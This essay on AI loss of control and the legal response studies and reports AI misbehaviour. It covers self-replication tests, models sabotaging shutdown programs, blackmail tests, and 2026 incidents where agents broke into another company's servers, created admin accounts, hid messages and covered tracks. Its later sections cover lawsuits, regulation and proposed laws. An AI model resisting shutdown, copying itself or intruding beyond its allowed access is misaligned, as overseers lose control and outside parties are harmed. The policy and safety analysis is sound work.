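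### Can a model copy itself or resist shutdown?

An escaped model would be much harder to stop if it could set up copies of itself on other computers. Researchers at Fudan University tested this in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They gave two openly available models software for running commands, access to their own files and an instruction to replicate. Meta's model produced a working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The files included the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the experiment did not test whether a model could obtain weights that its developer guards, which is the hardest step for such a model.

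AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests the separate skills a model would need to replicate on its own. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, setting up the copy, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple defenses, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive an attempt to remove them. The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

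Those models are now well over a year old, and the July agents had clearly surpassed them in some respects. When OpenAI cleaned up its network, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Agents based on a different model had also found material left behind by the earlier intruders and used it to regain administrator access. Similarly, at AISI, one agent left public instructions that later agents found and followed. Removing one group of agents may therefore not end an intrusion if later agents can use what the group left behind.

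OpenAI's description of the breach does not include any agent copying its own weights to an outside computer. A copy of a frontier model would need many specialised chips, which limits where it could run unnoticed. This constraint will weaken if developers learn to run equally capable models on less hardware.

Palisade Research ran the best-known test of resistance to shutdown. Its researchers asked models to solve a series of simple maths problems, then warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they requested the next one. Some models sabotaged the shutdown program so that they could finish. In tests reported in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), a larger study of more than a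 dozen models, found that some interfered in up to 97% of runs under certain instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They repeated the original test but stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the maths problems, and the models they examined no longer resisted. This makes a desire to survive an unlikely explanation for the original results. The finding is less reassuring about control, because a model may still disable an off switch just to finish its task, and the July agents also seem to have put finishing their tasks first.

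Anthropic has staged other conflicts between a model and the people instructing it, and in some of them models disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. The company reports substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models resorted to blackmail, but training against a known test may improve the score more than the behavior.

Uuk and colleagues assessed the strength of such experiments by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. For each study, three of them independently rated whether it measured the property it claimed to, covered the whole of that property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and gave the same rating to strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), self-preservation,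 persuasion, agency, and the pursuit of goals that a system learned by mistake. They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, "weakly implausible". They rated self-replication only "speculative", because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The ratings were low more because none of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would hold in real use than because any study found that models were safe. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The incidents of July 2026 supply some of the evidence it found missing, because they involved unprompted deception and reward hacking against real targets. They provide much less evidence about self-replication and resistance to shutdown. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers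 can ever responsibly get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and spread would require letting it try.

### Taking back a system that has spread

RAND, an American research organisation, published two studies in 2025 on what governments could do after a serious loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers the early stages of detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. It recommends that governments and developers agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control, which warning signs to look for and who to tell.

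OpenAI's experience supports this advice. The company detected the message board twice before the intrusion but did not alert the people making decisions. With agreed criteria, the on-call staff would not have had to rely on their own judgment alone. The criteria would also have helped Hugging Face, which went four days after its announcement without knowing whose system had attacked it.

Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three options for responding if containment failed and a hostile system had spread around the world. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to release specialised AI programs that would hunt the hostile system or compete with it for computing power.

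In a RAND study, Vermeer considers three ways to stop a rogue AI and finds none of them reliable. An electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grids and hospitals that people depend on, and might not disable well-protected computers. Shutting down the internet would take extraordinary cooperation, because it consists of many independently run networks that can route traffic around a break, and the people coordinating the response would lose access too. Programs released to hunt the rogue AI might fail, or become a second system that nobody could control. The study makes a strong case for prevention, because even a successful recovery could be a catastrophe.

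The early response matters because an escaped system may copy itself faster than searches can remove the copies. Suppose each search removes a share *f* of the copies, and each survivor makes *g* new ones before the next search. Each round then multiplies the number of copies by (1 − *f*)(1 + *g*), so the number falls only if *g* is less than *f*/(1 − *f*). If searches remove 90% of copies, the number falls as long as each survivor makes fewer than nine new ones. If they remove 75%, the limit is three.

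If an escaped system had 1,000 copies and each search found 90% of those remaining, four searches would probably remove them all, provided the survivors made no new copies. If each survivor made five new copies between searches, it would take about 14 searches. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found three of the four serious incidents now known, or 75%, and those records were on its own computers and had not been hidden. Searching other people's computers for a system that was hiding would presumably be harder, although investigators would also search more urgently.

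### What can be learned from the failures people caught

None of the incidents of 2026 led to a lasting loss of control. Besides the Hugging Face attack, AISI's test and Anthropic's four cases, Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI, bringing the total to at least 18. This record doesn't rule out a substantial risk per incident. If each had a 15% chance of leading to a lasting loss of control, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 18 did. The calculation assumes that the next model will be no better at escaping than the last, which is unlikely.

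The record also leaves out any incident that nobody noticed. Anthropic's January case would have been missing from it until August, and the case came to light only because staff were assembling files for someone else. Systems that hide badly are the most likely to appear in the record, so it probably makes AI systems look easier to catch than they are. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the July agents covered their tracks badly, but we can't infer from their behavior how many other agents covered theirs well.

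Contained incidents are strong evidence that a safeguard can fail, since one escape is enough to show that a sandbox has a hole. Years without an escape cannot show that the sandbox is secure. The July attack showed that frontier agents would break into another company's systems without instructions to do so, and that a leading developer could miss this for nine days. A regulator could reasonably require better monitoring on that evidence alone, without deciding how likely a takeover is.

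Developers could use drills to test their response times without waiting for another escape. A company could run a harmless program that imitates an escaped agent on its network, without warning the security team, and measure how long staff take to notice it, decide on a halt and find every copy. Drills would not reveal how a more capable system might hide, but they could have shown OpenAI in May that its warnings were not reaching the people who could act on them.

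## Can the law act between the warning and the harm?

OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised activity 45 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. If a similar warning came before a lasting loss of control, a court or regulator would have a few weeks to learn of it, decide what to do and make the company obey. American courts and regulators seldom act that fast, although they sometimes can.

### How long a lawsuit takes

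According to US federal court statistics, the median wait between filing a civil case and starting a trial is about three years. In older surveys of state courts, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that tort trials took about two years to reach a verdict. Most claims settle sooner, but the largest can take far longer. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in June 2008, 19 years after the spill. A developer estimating what a jury might award under Weil's scheme for near misses would have to allow for a similar delay and a similar cut.

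The lawsuits over chatbots have moved at an ordinary pace. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and allowed her to treat the app as a product. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, 22 months after Setzer's death. The parties kept the terms private, so other developers can't tell from the case how much they might have to pay for a similar harm.

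Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and helped him plan his suicide (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three other suits, over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. Courts may need years to decide whether it is, while the bill from Hawley and Durbin would settle the question by statute.

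But the companies changed their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. A year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the lawsuits, but this is roughly what Hawley predicted in 2023 when he called the threat of litigation a powerful tool. The threat worked because the harm, terrible as it was for each family, left the companies in business and their other customers alive.

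AI improves a great deal in the time a case takes. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models would handle tasks about four times as long by the end of a 15-month lawsuit like Garcia's, and 35 times as long after three years. The pace may now be faster. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI is doing more of the work. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, models would handle tasks about 1,200 times as long after three years.

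The comparison means that when a court judges a developer's precautions, they will usually be the ones taken for a model several generations old. The trend in task length may not last, though, and a model that can do a task 35 times as long is not 35 times as dangerous.

### Five months after the attack on Hugging Face

Officials responded quickly to the July attack by the standards of litigation. By 31 July, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee were asking OpenAI about its test environments. In August, a group of states wrote to the company demanding transparency, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena. The table counts days from 10 July, when the intrusion began.

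| Who acted | Formal step | Days | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena, 24 August | 45 | Documents, then a lawsuit |
| Senate subcommittee | Letter to OpenAI, 9 September | 61 | Documents, testimony and hearings |
| Florida's attorney general | Request for an injunction, 28 September | 80 | A court order limiting development |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas, reported 15 October | 97 | Documents, then an order to change conduct |

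Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. According to the Deccan Chronicle, he told Altman that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behavior, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. A Senate committee can compel documents and witnesses, but it cannot order a company to stop a training run. Only a new law could do that, which both chambers would have to pass and the president would normally have to sign.

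Even getting information has been hard. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for the logs of the incident. OpenAI replied on 31 August, but Casar (2026) wrote back that the answer was insufficient because the company had still not released them. In a separate letter on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. By then, two months after the attack, he was also worried about a different model. He said that GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest, was even harder to audit and more prone to deception.

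The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, has more power over companies than a Senate subcommittee does. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) presents the FTC's investigation of AI companies as a response to mounting concern about AI's dangers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that it began in the summer, and Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reported the subpoenas in mid-October. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, bring a case to force a company to change its practices, and ask a federal judge to block conduct in the meantime. But it has to show that the company treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, or broke competition law. Agents that break into another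 company's servers during a private test do not clearly fit those categories.

Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. The FTC may therefore move as fast or as slowly as the White House wants.

Florida, which has asked for the most, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the attack, mainly over ChatGPT's safety for children and what the company had told the public. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The case then moved to federal court, and Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent it back in September. Deciding which court should hear the case therefore took much of the summer.

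On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the motion, which cites the Hugging Face attack, the RubyGems incident and attempted hacks of US government websites. These incidents give Florida some of the evidence of likely harm that a claimant would normally lack. The motion also uses the company's own words against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

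No ruling had been reported by early December. A judge might well grant the parts of the request that concern children and refuse the rest, because an order about how OpenAI builds models has little to do with a complaint that it misled ChatGPT's users. If the court granted the whole request, it would be the first to restrain frontier AI development for safety reasons, and other states would probably file similar motions.

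Nearly five months after the attack, none of these bodies had ordered a developer to change how it trains or tests its models. They had compelled OpenAI to produce information, which is useful but doesn't restrain any AI system.

### When officials did act quickly

Two other episodes show that the law can act quickly. In the autumn of 2025, Cameo, a company that sells personalised celebrity videos, sued OpenAI for using the word "cameo" for a feature of its video generator Sora. On 21 November, less than a month after the complaint, a federal judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025) bound OpenAI's officers, directors and employees immediately. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge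 extended the ban in February while the case continued.

Trademark law made this easy because anyone could see the name on the product, judges have long experience deciding whether two names are confusingly similar, and OpenAI could comply by choosing another word. A judge asked to stop a training run would have to assess a danger that experts dispute, using evidence that the developer holds, and would know that a mistaken order might cost the company billions of dollars.

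The government moved even faster in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the directive of 12 June required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, but was not a general shutdown order. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day to be sure of complying.

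Officials can therefore make a frontier company stop offering a model within hours if a statute already gives them the power. But the June directive only limited who could use the models. It did not prevent Anthropic's American staff from training or testing them, and a similar order would not have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in July.

Officials who have the power to act may still not use it in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, but it did so only on 13 March 2019, three days after a similar crash in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people.

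### Whether a near miss brings rules in time

Many people who aren't worried about the slow pace of legislation expect a frightening accident to speed it up. They have a good example in thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide before the company withdrew it in November 1961.

Americans largely escaped. A US company applied to sell the drug in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was too weak. The company had meanwhile given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and a small number of American children were affected. The Washington Post told the public about Kelsey on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a much stricter drug law on 10 October, 87 days later. Companies now had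 to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could no longer start selling one because the FDA had missed a deadline to object.

Congress could move this fast because much of the work was already done. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble in Congress until the scandal revived it. An agency was also ready to apply the new law. Kelsey's power to refuse came from a 1938 act, passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. So a rule more than 20 years old protected most American families in 1961, while the new law protected people only from later drugs.

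The delay also did little harm. The German company had stopped selling thalidomide by the time Congress voted, and the drug did not become stronger during the debate. AI companies, by contrast, kept building more capable systems throughout the five months after the Hugging Face attack.

The response to asbestos was very different. In 1930, two British government investigators reported that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined had a lung-scarring disease, and Britain introduced dust controls the following year. The US government set its first nationwide workplace limit in 1971. It tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the last type of asbestos in commercial use remained legal until 2024.

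Asbestos usually takes decades to make people ill, so workers had often changed jobs before they knew they were sick. Some manufacturers also hid what they had learned about the danger. By the time workers fell ill, builders had put asbestos into millions of homes and ships. Lawsuits didn't make up for the lack of earlier rules. Asbestos workers won their first major court victory in 1973, and the largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its debts has at times paid victims about 5% of what their claims were worth.

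The attack on Hugging Face looks more like thalidomide than asbestos. It was sudden, investigators traced it to one company within days, and legislators had bills ready. In June, two House members had published a draft of more than 250 pages, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which EY (2026) says would require outside audits and incident reports from frontier developers. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Yet Congress had passed neither by early December, and bills still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse.

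The attack had no victims whom the public could picture. Congress voted in 1962 after newspapers had printed photographs of injured children, and stolen credentials have no comparable effect. If legislatures act only after people die, the near misses that offer lessons with the least harm are also the least likely to produce a law.

A gradual loss of control would be more like asbestos, since the damage would build up slowly and AI would be part of most institutions before anyone could prove harm. Two cases are too few to show how often the law acts in time, but in both, the people best protected were those whose government already had a rule.

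### The rules already on the books

Some rules for frontier AI exist, and most are new. The EU's AI Act has the broadest. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including safety testing, protecting the models from theft and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and then amended to resemble SB 53, require large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents.

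The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Semafor's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called it self-regulatory, and Kornbluh quotes a description of it as "morally binding". Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

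| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Internal use | Partly | Yes, in safety plans and regular risk summaries | Yes, in safety plans | Standards for internal controls due January 2027 |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No legal deadline |
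| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| Power to halt | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | None in the act | None in the act | None |

The reporting deadlines look fast enough to have helped in 2026. If OpenAI had been obliged to report what its staff noticed on 26 May, the report would have been due in California by 10 June, a month before the intrusion, and in New York, which allows 72 hours, by 29 May.

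However, OpenAI would probably not have had to report anything in May. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents had hurt nobody by then. Even the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. A reporting duty meant to provide warning has to cover alarming but harmless events, such as an agent reaching a network it was not supposed to access.

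Laws also cover internal use unevenly. The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that a company places on the European market. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to assess risks during development too, but Meta declined to sign. A developer that never released a model in Europe could use it internally without falling under most of the Act. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Those summaries would give officials the company's own view of the risks, and in May the company believed its tests were under control.

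An executive order of 2 June also lets federal officials vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, though Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. The vetting process is confidential, and in September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI and its allies, urged President Trump to publish it. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends overseeing drugs.

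### A fine can come too late as well

Unlike damages, which follow an injury, a regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule before anyone is hurt. But if a fine is the only sanction, it deters the company only if the company expects the regulator to discover the breach, prove it and collect the money before any catastrophe. If a breach in May led to a lasting loss of control in July, by December no one would be left to impose the fine, or no one would have the power to enforce it. The company therefore has the same reason to discount the fine as to discount damages.

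The maximum penalties are also too low to make a company carry out an expensive precaution or give up a lead over its rivals. In the earlier illustration, a developer saved $10 billion by skipping a precaution, and a regulator that caught half of all violations needed a fine of just over $20 billion to deter this. Under SB 53, the developer would have to commit 10,000 violations before the maximum penalties matched its saving. The EU can fine a company with $100 billion in revenue up to $3 billion, which is a serious sum but still too little. The penalties may be high enough to enforce what these laws mostly require, which is publishing and reporting, because a company saves little by filing a report late.

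A power to halt the activity avoids most of this difficulty, because an inspector who closes a building site doesn't need to work out what the builder would have paid after a collapse. An order to halt a frontier developer's work would have to apply while the model was still in training or testing. The EU can have a model withdrawn from the market, but the model that caused most of the trouble in July was never on the market. The EU also couldn't have fined OpenAI at the time, because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended.

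A halt also needs someone willing to order it, and the FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on discretion. A law could reduce that risk by making the halt automatic. A developer whose agents broke out of a test environment would have to stop the test and get the regulator's permission to restart. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on its own authority.

### Proposals that would act earlier

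By the end of November, members of Congress and at least one governor had proposed several ways to close these gaps. Kornbluh, who favors most of them, describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. The bill would require outside review earlier than any current American law does, although a research test like OpenAI's might not count as broad use. An expert report that Newsom commissioned would go further on shutdowns by making companies prove they can shut a model down and letting the state order a shutdown.

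Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires. Agencies often miss such deadlines. Kornbluh proposes writing default rules into the statute that take effect if the agency is late, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1984. That law barred companies from burying certain wastes in the ground unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by fixed dates. This gave the waste industry, which might otherwise have welcomed delay, a strong interest in the agency finishing on time. An AI law could similarly bar anyone from training a model above a certain size until the standards exist.

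The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would intervene earliest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Because the ban applies to building a system, it doesn't depend on catching an escape or on a test that a deceptive model might pass. Its weakness is the list of traits. An article in Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If that reading is right, legislators would have to narrow the definition, which might then miss a dangerous system. Casar has since made a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, his priority for the next Congress. That ban would be narrower, but officials would need to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement, given that AI already writes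 much of the companies' code.

OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits among themselves. On 30 November, The Next Web reported a proposal from Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman under which developers would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposal resembles an industry-wide if-then commitment. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limit. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score.

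Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. The model behind the July attack was dangerous partly because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent, and a limit on text prediction would not have accounted for that. An agreement among competitors would also leave each company free to withdraw, and it might need the kind of antitrust exemption that Hawley opposed in September. A statute setting the same limit would solve both of these problems, but it would still need a better measure than text prediction.

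In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped.

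A six-week delay would make Anthropic's next model safer if its staff spent the time fixing weaknesses that would otherwise have gone into training, even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. The estimate is a much better argument against relying on one company's restraint to buy time for legislation than against the delay itself. Congress took 87 days to pass the drug law after the thalidomide story broke, with a bill already written, and Anthropic's delay would give it two or three more days.

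### Developers in other countries

An American law could require every American company to wait, but a Chinese developer might carry on. Courts and regulators can reach a foreign company mainly through its assets or its customers. The EU relies on customers, applying its rules to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to obey them. This works well for companies that want to sell in Europe, but it does nothing about one that trains a dangerous system at home and uses it only there, even though a loss of control would affect other countries too.

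Openly published models are even harder to regulate. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a government can forbid companies to host or sell the model, but it can't recall the copies. To prevent those copies from spreading, a rule would have to apply before the developer published the weights, and only the Chinese government could enforce such a rule on a developer in Hangzhou.

Whether American restraint would give China the lead, as opponents of early rules often argue, depends on how far behind Chinese companies are and how they keep up. Kornbluh notes that Chinese companies have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. To the extent that they rely on copying, slower American progress would slow them too, and better security would slow them further. But no American statute could stop a country determined to build advanced AI by itself.

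An agreement between the United States and China could work if each could check that the other was complying. Inspectors can detect large training runs, so verification is at least conceivable, but an agreement looked unlikely in late 2026. Trump had said during a visit to China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. Domestic rules can still do some good in the meantime. The systems that escaped their test environments in 2026 belonged to American companies, which would have had to obey an order from the federal or California government.
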